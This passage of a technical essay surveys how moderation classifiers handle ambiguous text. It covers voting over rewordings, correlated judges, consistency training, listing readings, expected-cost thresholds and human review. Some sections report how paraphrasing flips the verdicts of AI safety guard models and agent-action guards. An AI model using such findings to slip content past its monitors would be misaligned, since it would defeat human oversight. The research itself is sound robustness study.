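$$1 - 0.7^7 \approx 0.92$$

but the chance that a majority does is

$$\sum_{i=4}^{7} \binom{7}{i}\, 0.3^i\, 0.7^{7-i} \approx 0.13$$

A majority vote would therefore usually miss the complaint, even if the classifier judged every rewording correctly. With fifteen rewordings, the chance of catching it falls to 5%.

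The company could instead flag the review if the classifier flags any of the seven rewordings. But if the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rewordings of ordinary happy reviews, and these errors are independent, the false alarm rate rises to $1 - 0.99^7$, or about 7%. The table shows the rules in between.

| Flags needed out of seven | Chance of catching the complaint | Chance of a false alarm on an ordinary happy review |
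|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 4 (a majority) | 13% | 0.00003% |

Requiring two flags looks like a good compromise because the table leaves out guests who write the same breakfast sentence but mean that they chose the Grand for another reason. Their sentence gets the same rewordings, so the two-flag rule would flag them 67% of the time too. Rewording can reveal that a sentence has a complaint reading, but not whether the guest meant it. Asking a model to list the readings is a more direct way to find them.

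The calculation also assumes independence, which is doubtful when one model writes all seven versions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated ones are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors. With $\rho$ at 0.3, seven votes are equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes. The study tested giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy to make the errors less alike, but this did not help.

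Using different models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language-model judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate their shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes when deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

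These studies measured the errors of judges, not a rewriter's choice between readings, so the correlation for rewordings could be higher or lower. If it were 0.3, the chance that at least one of seven rewordings keeps the complaint would fall from 92% to about 70%. (This figure uses the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for repeated choices that tend to agree.)

### How often rewording changes a verdict

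Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured label flips in six open guard models, which score how safe a chatbot's answer is. In one example, a model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Both are refusals, but a threshold of 0.5 would label the second unsafe.

They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from a collection about toxic language. The model then reworded each answer and discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. An answer counted as flipped if at least one of its remaining rewordings received the opposite label. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped, grouped by the original answer's score.

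| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Uncertain (between) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

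Rewording almost never flipped a model's confident ratings of "safe", but it flipped 36% to 75% of its confident ratings of "unsafe". Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers were confidently rated unsafe. The rates also depend on the number of rewordings, as with Iyyer and colleagues' broken examples.

Some of the flips may be justified, because some rewordings may have changed the meaning. Qwen also checked whether the rewordings were equivalent to the originals, and on a standard test of sentence similarity, human ratings confirmed only 64% of the pairs it accepted. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but then it found just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. Its acceptances may be more reliable on real rewordings, because more of those are equivalent to begin with. Still, the paper's examples include the pair "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent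 any unauthorized access", which Llama Guard scored 0.21 and 0.90. The second instruction excludes fewer people, so a different verdict may be correct.

A newer study, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), found much smaller effects. It tested 19 guards that check each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. The study reworded the user's request in six ways, including typing errors, a terse style and a paraphrase by a person, but left the action unchanged. It also ran a placebo that altered only the spaces in the request.

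The placebo alone changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once each guard's placebo rate is subtracted, rewording changed at most 1.4% of the verdicts of any general-purpose model, and between 1.3% and 3.5% for four models built specifically to check agents. Translating the request into another language usually had a larger effect than rewording it in English.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text being judged, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded a request that accompanied it. The newer study also counted each verdict separately, so one flip among several rewordings had less effect on its figures. A guard as stable as the general-purpose models in that study makes few errors of this kind for voting over rewordings to correct.

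Stable verdicts don't prove that a model understands the text. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash kept the same verdicts under every rewording, but it also gave identical verdicts in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the request, so it made no visible use of the request on this test. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found a more worrying case among models that answer questions about medical images. One model had a flip rate of only 1.5% under rewording, but 98.5% of its results fell into the paper's "dangerous" category, which covers answers that stay consistent without relying on the image.

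### Training a classifier to ignore wording

Rewording every text costs time and computation, so a company may prefer to train the classifier on rewordings beforehand. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard model to give all rewordings of an answer the same score. Their consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

where $p_i$ is the safety score of rewording $i$ and $\hat{p}$ is a common target calculated from all the scores. This requires no human labels. It also means that the training rewards agreement, whether or not the common score is correct.

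The choice of training target matters. Suppose five rewordings of an unsafe answer score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, where a lower score means less safe. Training towards their mean, 0.39, would raise the three lowest scores, which are the most accurate. A model that called everything safe would never flip. In the experiments, training towards the mean usually produced the fewest flips, but apparently by pushing scores towards "safe", and some models no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe.

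Training towards the mean lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels, by 0.7% in the larger models and 1.3% in the smaller ones, relative to their accuracy before this training. Training towards the median lowered it by 0.6% and 1.5%, respectively.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore set the target according to the shape of the distribution. They convert the scores to log-odds and compare the quartiles to see which side is more spread out. The target is the 25th percentile (0.15 in the example) if a few rewordings score much safer than the rest, and the 75th if a few score much less safe. If the distribution is roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

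The next table shows the results, in percentages, before and after training with this target. The last column comes from a separate test with styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy on BeaverTails | Flips among confidently safe answers, new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
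| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

The average flip rate fell by 58% in relative terms, and average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. The small ShieldGemma model's flip rate fell the most in relative terms, but the model was still wrong about half the time.

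With the new styles, flips among confidently unsafe answers fell in all six models, but flips among confidently safe answers rose in three of them. A flip on a safe answer means that the model labelled at least one rewording of it unsafe. If the same happened to a hotel's classifier, the training could cause more false alarms about happy guests who write in an unusual style.

Flip rates by group can also improve even if no verdict changes. Temperature scaling, a common way to make a model's scores less overconfident, divides the log-odds of every score by a constant $T$. With $T = 5$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69, but no score crosses 0.5, so every verdict stays the same. In the ShieldGemma models, temperature scaling reduced the flip rate in the uncertain group from about 50% to 3%, presumably because many stable answers moved into that group. A developer should therefore also report the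 flip rate across all answers.

Consistency training has the wrong aim when the original text is ambiguous. Suppose five rewordings of the breakfast sentence express the harmless reading and score about 0.9, while two express the complaint and score 0.1. Because most of the scores are high, the target is about 0.9. Training would then teach the classifier to pass the two complaints, even though they are unambiguous. Checking each rewording against the original might not prevent this, because each matches one of the original's readings. Checking the rewordings against each other would be safer, since the two groups contradict each other.

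### What rewording preserves and what it erases

Rewording a text cannot remove a problem that lies in its meaning. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that voting over seven rewrites gave six open models no protection on average against requests with this kind of problem, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning. For the same reason, a classifier that doesn't recognise an ironic complaint gains little from seven faithful rewrites of it.

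The opposite failure occurs when the evidence is in the wording itself. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested whether detectors of AI-written text would work better on paraphrases than on the original. They had a model paraphrase 100 documents by people and 100 by language models, five times each. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a machine-written text above a human one, so 0.5 would be guessing. Using the paraphrases lowered Fast-DetectGPT's score from 0.95 to 0.81, and lowered the score of a simpler detector, which measures how predictable the words are, from 0.86 to 0.63.

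The paraphrases shrank the difference between the two kinds of text in average Fast-DetectGPT score from 4.80 to 1.18, because every paraphrase partly reflected the style of the model that wrote it. Detecting AI-written text is an extreme case, since the answer depends more on style than on meaning. But an ambiguous sentence also loses its second reading when a model rewords it. A company that uses rewordings should therefore classify the original as well, and keep it for any later check that has more context.

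## Listing the possible readings and judging each

When a classifier votes over rewordings of a text, chance determines which readings it sees. A company can instead ask a language model to list every reading, have the classifier judge each one, and weight each verdict by how likely the reading is. For "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast", a good list would state the complaint and the harmless reading in separate sentences.

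Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, propose a similar sequence for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their system would check whether either sentence is ambiguous, identify the type of ambiguity, write unambiguous versions and pass each to the classifier. A single prompt can cover much of this sequence. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses one prompt to have a model label a question ambiguous or unambiguous, explain the label and list the possible interpretations.

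### How well models detect ambiguity

The AmbiEnt dataset was an early large test of this ability. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected 1,645 pairs of sentences and counted a pair as ambiguous only if its different readings change whether one sentence follows from the other. That definition suits a classifier because it ignores ambiguity that doesn't affect the verdict. In one pair, "There will be more interesting seminars" can mean that there will be a larger number of interesting seminars or that the seminars will be more interesting than the current ones. In a sample of the ambiguous pairs, only about 9% were ambiguous because of their grammatical structure, as this one is, while most involved word senses, implied meanings or other causes.

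Nine online workers labelled each ambiguous pair and agreed little more than they would have by chance. Their kappa was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When they labelled versions that spelled out one reading, kappa rose to 0.67. Much of their disagreement therefore came from the ambiguity of the text rather than from differences in opinion.

Workers accepted the readings and labels from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for 32% of the pairs they checked, compared with 90% for the readings that linguists had written. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence might have either meaning, that it could only have the first, and that it could only have the second.

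*Trick or Neat* asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous, using eight different prompts. On sentences such as the one about the telescope, average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%, when guessing would give about 50%. A Gemma model that answered yes to almost everything scored highest. Probes on the models' internal states at the last noun or the final punctuation mark reached 90% accuracy or more, but the researchers trained and tested them on 142 variants of a single sentence. The probes may partly have learned which nouns name things to look through, which would not help with the breakfast sentence.

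Newer models did little better in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*. Twelve Gemma and Qwen models were 43% to 63% accurate at identifying ambiguous sentences. Since 58% of the sentences were unambiguous, a program that always answered "unambiguous" would have beaten ten of the twelve. Step-by-step reasoning made most models' answers more balanced, but often somewhat less accurate.

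A yes-or-no question about ambiguity can lose a reading that the model has already found. Qwen3-32B was given a Chinese phrase that can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery", and it described both readings in its written reasoning. It then dismissed one as less natural and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous, whereas a request to list the readings would have kept both.

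Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, built a detector on such lists. A model writes out possible clarifications of a question, merges those that mean the same and estimates how likely each remaining reading is. The ambiguity score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of reading $k$. It is zero for a single reading and highest when several are equally likely.

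The researchers measured how often each method scores an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one, where guessing gives 50%. One of their three datasets, Ambrosia, contains database questions that are vague or structurally ambiguous. On this dataset, with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking directly gave 58% and counting the listed clarifications gave 53%. Merging duplicate clarifications raised the 53% to 61%, so a long list is a poor sign of ambiguity until a model has merged the duplicates. Averaged over all datasets and models, the full method scored 63%, and the best method that also generated answers scored 61%. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* reports similar averages for its small mechanical changes, 61% to 64%, compared with 49% to 58% for asking directly.

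A detector this weak saves little work as a first step. Suppose its scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for ambiguous and unambiguous texts. At 63%, a company that wants to catch 90% of the ambiguous texts must also pass 79% of the unambiguous ones to the next step. It may as well list readings for every text it has the capacity to check. In Nahum and colleagues' tests, listing, merging and weighing readings took fewer than 200 output tokens per question and about three calls to the model. All these results come from models that are at least a year old or fairly small, and a current leading model may detect ambiguity better.

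### Finding the readings a model leaves out

A list of readings is useful only if it includes the one the writer meant. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that models differ in which valid readings they reach, and that larger, more capable models tend to reach more. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) scores answers partly on whether they list every reading. In one of its questions, a speaker has a lot of backstory to explain and gets the reply "Drop the lore man". An answer earns full credit only if it explains that the reply can mean either "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out".

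Sampling the same model repeatedly may not reveal the missing reading. The Chinese study sampled 50 translations of a phrase that can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B produced the two readings about equally often. The version trained to follow instructions produced the first reading all 50 times, while its larger counterpart, Qwen2.5-14B, produced the second all 50 times. Combining the outputs of these last two models would have found both readings.

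Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, trained a separate model to find what the first one leaves out. Their system turns questions into queries in SQL, a language for searching databases. One of their examples is "return the rating of each hotel", where the rating may be the hotel's stars, its guests' scores or both. The system works in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B receives the question and the database and lists all the readings it can find.
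2. A second copy of Llama, fine-tuned for the purpose, receives the question, the database and the list. It adds any missing readings or reports that the list is complete.
3. A Qwen model for writing code turns each reading into a query.

To find incomplete lists for training the second copy, the researchers compared query results, because it is difficult to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. If none of the queries written from the first model's list returned the same result as a known correct query, the list was missing the reading behind the correct query, and the second copy learned to supply it. The researchers built about 5,000 questions with known readings by replacing the name of a table or column with two different synonyms.

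The table shows the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the system found at least one correct query, and the percentage for which it found every correct query. AmbiQT contains the same kind of examples the system was trained on, while Ambrosia was new to it.

| Method | AmbiQT, at least one | AmbiQT, all | Ambrosia, at least one | Ambrosia, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write queries directly | 62.3 | 12.3 | 29.4 | 0.9 |
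| List readings first | 81.8 | 26.0 | 81.9 | 16.9 |
| List readings, then have the model correct its list | 77.4 | 13.9 | 65.7 | 5.9 |
| List readings, then add missing ones | 92.3 | 53.2 | 84.4 | 18.8 |

Listing readings before writing queries helped on both datasets. Adding missing readings doubled full coverage on AmbiQT but raised it by only 2 points on Ambrosia, which has other types of ambiguity. Having the model correct its own list worsened results because the model deleted valid readings, much as Qwen3-32B rejected one of its own valid readings.

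The 18.8% understates how often the lists were complete. Even when the researchers supplied Ambrosia's own human-written readings, the system found every correct query for only 49% of the questions, so many of the failures came from writing the queries. A monitor also has an easier task, because its list must include the violating reading but can omit some of the harmless ones. But if the list omits the violating reading, later steps can't recover it.

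Saparina and Lapata's system never removes a wrong reading. They consider this a minor problem because users can ignore interpretations that don't apply. A monitor has no user to do this, so every wrong reading on its list could cause a false alarm. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* trains a model with rewards for covering all the valid answers when a request is ambiguous and for leaving out extra ones when it isn't. The training needs only examples of correct answers, not a written list of readings.

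### Separating ambiguous text from an unstable classifier

Suppose the hotel chain's classifier judges each reading of a review several times and half of all the verdicts are "complaint". The sentence may be ambiguous, or the classifier may be unable to make up its mind about a clear sentence. Let $w_r$ be the probability of reading $r$, $v_r$ the share of runs in which the classifier calls that reading a complaint, and $\bar v$ the weighted average of these shares. The variance of the verdicts then splits into two parts:

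$$\bar v(1-\bar v) = \sum_r w_r (v_r - \bar v)^2 + \sum_r w_r\, v_r (1 - v_r)$$

The sum with $(v_r - \bar v)^2$ measures ambiguity, and the other sum measures instability. If two equally likely readings get shares of 1 and 0, all of the 0.25 variance comes from ambiguity, and learning what the guest meant would settle the verdict. If both get 0.5, all of it comes from instability, and learning what the guest meant would not help.

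Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, make the same separation for questions about medical databases. "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" may refer to the patients' age now or at diagnosis. Their system, CLUES, generates three readings of a question and three answers to each. Since answers can be more or less alike, it works with tables of similarity, $W_{II}$ among the readings and $W_{RR}$ among the answers. Another table, $W_{IR}$, records which answer came from which reading, and $W_{RI}$ is the same table turned on its side. The system calculates

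$$S = W_{RR} - W_{RI}\,(W_{II} + \epsilon I)^{-1}\, W_{IR}$$

which removes the similarity among answers that the readings account for. (The small constant $\epsilon$ only makes the inversion possible.) The entropy of what remains is the instability score, and the entropy of the readings is the ambiguity score.

The researchers split 2,180 results at the median of each score, which gave four groups of nearly equal size.

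| Readings | Answers to the same reading | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Stable | 1.5% |
| Different | Stable | 3.3% |
| Similar | Unstable | 3.8% |
| Different | Unstable | 8.9% |

The group with both problems contained a quarter of the results and 51% of the errors. These figures are less reliable than they look because they come from only 109 questions, each put to five models in four configurations. In this test, a single measure of how much the answers varied predicted errors about as well as the instability score did. Two scores are still useful because they call for different responses. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi recommend asking the user for clarification when ambiguity is high and having someone check the output when instability is high.

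Neither score detects an error that a model makes every time. Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes in an earlier part of the study seemed to be of this kind, and instability often predicted them poorly. A hotel classifier that had learned to treat "We did not" as a sign of a complaint would also look perfectly stable.

### When to flag

Once each reading has a verdict and a probability, the company has to turn them into one decision. The probability that the text breaks the policy is

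$$P(\text{violation}) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(\text{violation} \mid r)$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability of reading $r$ given the text and its context. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Passing the text has an expected cost of $P \cdot C_M$, and flagging it has one of $(1-P) \cdot C_{FA}$. Flagging is cheaper when

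$$P(\text{violation}) > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this rule and credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan with the explanation. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The rule can require flagging a text that is probably harmless. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) compares this to a bank that declines a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Suppose 30% of the guests who write the breakfast sentence mean it as a complaint. Out of 100 such reviews, a classifier that judges only the most likely reading passes them all and misses 30 complaints, which do as much harm as 600 false alarms. Flagging all 100 causes 70 false alarms.

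The next table compares three policies for a sentence with two readings, one of them a complaint.

| Probability of the complaint reading | Judge only the likeliest reading | Flag if any reading is a complaint | Expected-cost rule, threshold 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 30% | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| 1% | Pass | Flag | Pass |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and for a text with two readings the expected-cost rule gives the same verdict as judging only the more likely one. With three readings, the verdicts can differ. If a review has a 40% chance of being harmless and a 30% chance of being each of two different complaints, its most likely reading is harmless, but there is a 60% chance that it is a complaint.

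Context changes $P(r)$. If the same guest wrote "We booked the Grand for its pool" in the previous sentence, the probability of the complaint reading might fall from 30% to 1%, and the review would pass. The rule therefore flags an ambiguous sentence only when the available evidence leaves too much risk.

However, *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the formula requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the texts given a 5% probability of being violations are violations. Scores that only rank texts in the right order are not enough. A threshold of 4.8% is especially demanding, because an estimate of 6% when the true probability is 3% changes the verdict.

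A company can avoid some of this difficulty by weighting false alarms and misses by their seriousness and choosing the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total on labelled examples. In the Wikipedia study, thresholds chosen this way gave lower totals than the ones from the formula. But when a false alarm was weighted more than 30 times as heavily as a miss, the best threshold was 1, at which the classifier no longer distinguished vandalism from ordinary edits.

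### Far-fetched readings

Almost any sentence has some strange reading, and a thorough list may include it. The BBC headline "teach teens to help stab victims" has a violent reading that no newspaper reader would believe. Flagging a text whenever one of its readings breaks the policy would block that headline and much other ordinary text. Liu and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which 5% of the sentences in one collection had at least 650,000 possible analyses when the researchers counted every way of combining words such as "every" and "some".

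Models also produce readings that a sentence doesn't have. When *Trick or Neat* asked for the meanings of variants of the telescope sentence, a telescope saw the man in one answer and a mug witnessed the scene in another. In the Chinese study, Qwen3-32B rated a plain statement about trusting scientific evidence as the more ambiguous of two sentences, on the grounds that people might understand "scientific evidence" differently. A model could also list a complaint among the readings of "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short", although the complete sentence rules it out. If the model gave that reading a probability of 10%, the expected-cost rule would flag a happy guest's comment.

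Liu and colleagues measured over-flagging on 200 political claims that fact-checkers had examined. They had a model paraphrase each claim five times and used a classifier to decide how each paraphrase related to the original. If the classifier gave more than one answer for any paraphrase, the claim was flagged as ambiguous. This method flagged 88.8% of the claims in which the fact-checkers had described an ambiguity, but those made up only 12.4% of all flagged claims. Some of the other flags were justified, because Liu and colleagues found many real ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned, but a monitor would still have to deal with every flag.

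Assigning each reading a probability is the main protection against far-fetched readings. If the violent reading of the BBC headline has a probability of 0.1%, the headline passes under the expected-cost rule. But small overestimates add up. If a model lists six far-fetched readings as violations and gives each a probability of 1%, they total 6%, which is above the threshold, even if their true total is close to zero.

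How a system calculates the weights therefore matters. If it counts how often each reading appears in a list, two readings that appear once each get 50%, however odd one of them is. Nahum and colleagues' example is "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which could refer to Canadian or Australian money but usually means the American note. Asking a model to estimate the likelihoods should correct this, but in their tests it improved ambiguity detection by up to 1 point on Ambrosia and lowered it by 1 to 5 points on questions about images. Those tests measured detection, so they don't show whether the likelihoods were accurate enough for a threshold of 4.8%.

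It is safer to keep an odd reading on the list at a very low probability than to delete it, because the odd reading is sometimes the intended one, as in the story where someone mistakes a telescope for a dress. The model can then estimate that probability again when more context arrives. To check the estimates, a company can collect ambiguous texts whose meaning it later learns, for example by asking the guests, and compare the probability the model gave each reading with how often that reading was correct.

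## When to send an unclear text to a person

A classifier that can't determine what a text means can abstain, which means sending the text to a person instead of passing or flagging it. This suits ambiguous texts because a person can sometimes find out what the writer meant, for example by looking up whether a guest ever stayed at the Grand.

### When a review is worth its cost

Abstention adds a third option to the expected-cost rule. Let $P$ be the probability that the text breaks the policy and $C_R$ the cost of a review by a person. If the reviewer always reaches the right verdict, a review is the cheapest option when

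$$C_R < \min\{P \cdot C_M,\ (1-P) \cdot C_{FA}\}$$

Suppose again that a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and that having a person review a text costs half as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost is $20P$ for passing a text, $1-P$ for flagging it and 0.5 for reviewing it, so a person should review every text with a $P$ between 2.5% and 50%. "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast" has a $P$ of 30%, which falls in that range. Flagging 100 such texts has an expected cost of 70, while having a person review them costs 50.

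The saving disappears if the reviewer has no more information than the classifier. A reviewer who sees only the breakfast sentence faces the same odds and would do best to flag all 100, which costs 120 including the reviewer's time. So the system should send the booking record or the guest's other sentences along with the unclear one.

### Why confidence is a poor trigger

Sending people only the texts on which the model has low confidence misses ambiguous texts for which it has high confidence in one reading. For example, a model may misclassify "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short" as a complaint with 97% confidence, and then no reviewer will see the sentence.

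*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this problem with 539 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version missing a necessary detail. In one example, "the Jammu region" became "that region". Five models asked for clarification on 0% to 3.5% of the unclear questions. They usually picked an interpretation and answered, with less uncertainty than on clear questions they got wrong. All 16 uncertainty measures became worse at identifying bad answers once the test included unclear questions. The score for GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.305, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

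The prompt told the models to give only a one-sentence answer, which probably discouraged them from asking anything. The questions also lacked information rather than being grammatically ambiguous. Still, the result fits structural ambiguity, where a model can just as easily pick one reading and stick to it.

Low confidence is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be an unstable model rather than an ambiguous text. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate ambiguity signal helps predict errors from uncertainty. The method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) can provide such a signal. It adds different clarifications to an input and measures how much the model's predictions then disagree. Using this method, the hotel would send a review to a person when its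 likely readings get different verdicts, even if the model is sure about the original.

### Calibration and the direction of errors

A model's confidence does help identify ordinary errors. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu tested six general-purpose models and four guard models on seven safety benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence but were right 74% of the time. When the least confident half of the items went to people, the average error rate fell from 26% on all items to 15% on the rest.

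A well-calibrated model's confidence did not always single out its errors. OLMo-2-7B was the best calibrated of the five models in the main ranking, but 25% of the verdicts in the half it kept were still wrong. Gemma-2-9B was less well calibrated, yet its error rate fell from 17% to 8%. Temperature scaling reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the order of the items, so a company that sends a fixed share of texts to people would send the same ones before and after scaling.

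The models also made different kinds of errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. If a classifier like OLMo handles the hotel's reviews, the company should send more of its "no complaint" verdicts to people, since most of its errors are missed complaints.

### Contested texts and costly errors

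A company may want people to review the texts that human judges would disagree about, or the texts for which an automatic verdict would do the most harm. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) shows that these goals need different triggers for human review. The study used 142,658 public comments, each with the share of human raters who called it toxic, and a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

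The model's confidence had almost no relation to human disagreement (correlation −0.04). The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided the raters. Asking the same model about six types of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and averaging its uncertainty over the answers gave a better signal. This average ranked the more contested of two comments higher 75% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's uncertainty when asked only about toxicity. On a second dataset, about hate speech, the advantage vanished (52%), apparently because the six questions no longer matched what people disagreed about.

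When the goal was to reduce costs, the result reversed. Choosing comments by the model's plain uncertainty worked better than choosing them by the six questions, which was about as good as choosing at random. Yadav set the cost of a miss at 5, a false alarm at 1 and a review at 0.5. With those values, reviewing a comment has the lowest expected cost when the probability of toxicity is between 10% and 50%. At 50%, where raters disagree most, removing the comment has the same expected cost as reviewing it.

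Ranking texts by the model's uncertainty alone did well partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity so much that only about 24% of texts with a score of 0.5 were actually toxic, which is well inside the range where human review is worthwhile. Recalibrating the model would move its point of greatest uncertainty to 50% and remove this advantage. Yadav advises companies with calibrated probabilities to rank texts by the expected loss from the automatic verdict.

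### Agreement in verdict and in reasoning

Another possible trigger is disagreement between several automatic judges. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) used GPT-5.4-Nano as five judges, with prompts that stressed harm prevention, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each judge wrote a justification and decided whether to keep or remove a comment. Wawer and Chudziak compared the judges' reasons as well as their decisions.

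The researchers turned each justification into a vector $e_i$ and averaged the similarity of all ten pairs:

$$S = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i<j} \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

Reasoning counted as similar if $S$ was at least 0.72, and verdicts counted as agreeing if at least four of the five matched. These two criteria sorted 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset into four categories. The last column shows how much human annotators' ratings varied, on a scale from 0 to 1.

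| Category | Reasoning | Verdicts | Comments | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Differ | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Differ | 635 | 0.73 |

People disagreed most about comments where the judges gave similar reasons for different verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that such cases may involve a conflict of values, which more information would not resolve. Their method had an F1 score of 0.59 at identifying the quarter of comments people disagreed about most, compared with 0.50 for the split in the judges' votes alone. Sending every comment to a person would score 0.40. When all five judges had the same prompt, the method scored 0.50 and lost its advantage.

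The categories are less useful for ambiguous sentences. If two judges read the breakfast sentence differently, both their reasons and their verdicts should differ, which puts it in the largest category, with 63.5% of the comments. No company could send that many to people. There was also considerable human disagreement in the category that Wawer and Chudziak propose for automatic decisions, where reasons and verdicts both agree, although 41 comments are too few for a firm conclusion. If one model misreads a garden-path sentence, it may do so under all five prompts, and the agreement will make its answer look reliable.

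### How often moderators disagree

Sending a text to a person doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, covering five years up to November 2022. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators, human or automatic, had taken opposite actions on the same post or comment.

Many disputes concerned the writer's intent. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading, in which users of one community enter another to manipulate its discussions, was also more common in disputed cases. Rules about format, such as a minimum length, caused few disagreements.

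Some disputes were simple corrections of software, as when a filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the banned string "tren". Bots took part in 46% of the disputed actions, so disputes among people alone made up about 7% of all logged actions. That figure doesn't measure how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every case, because many undisputed cases may have had only one moderator. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier audits that compared moderators' judgements of the same comments and found disagreement on 13% and 23% of them.

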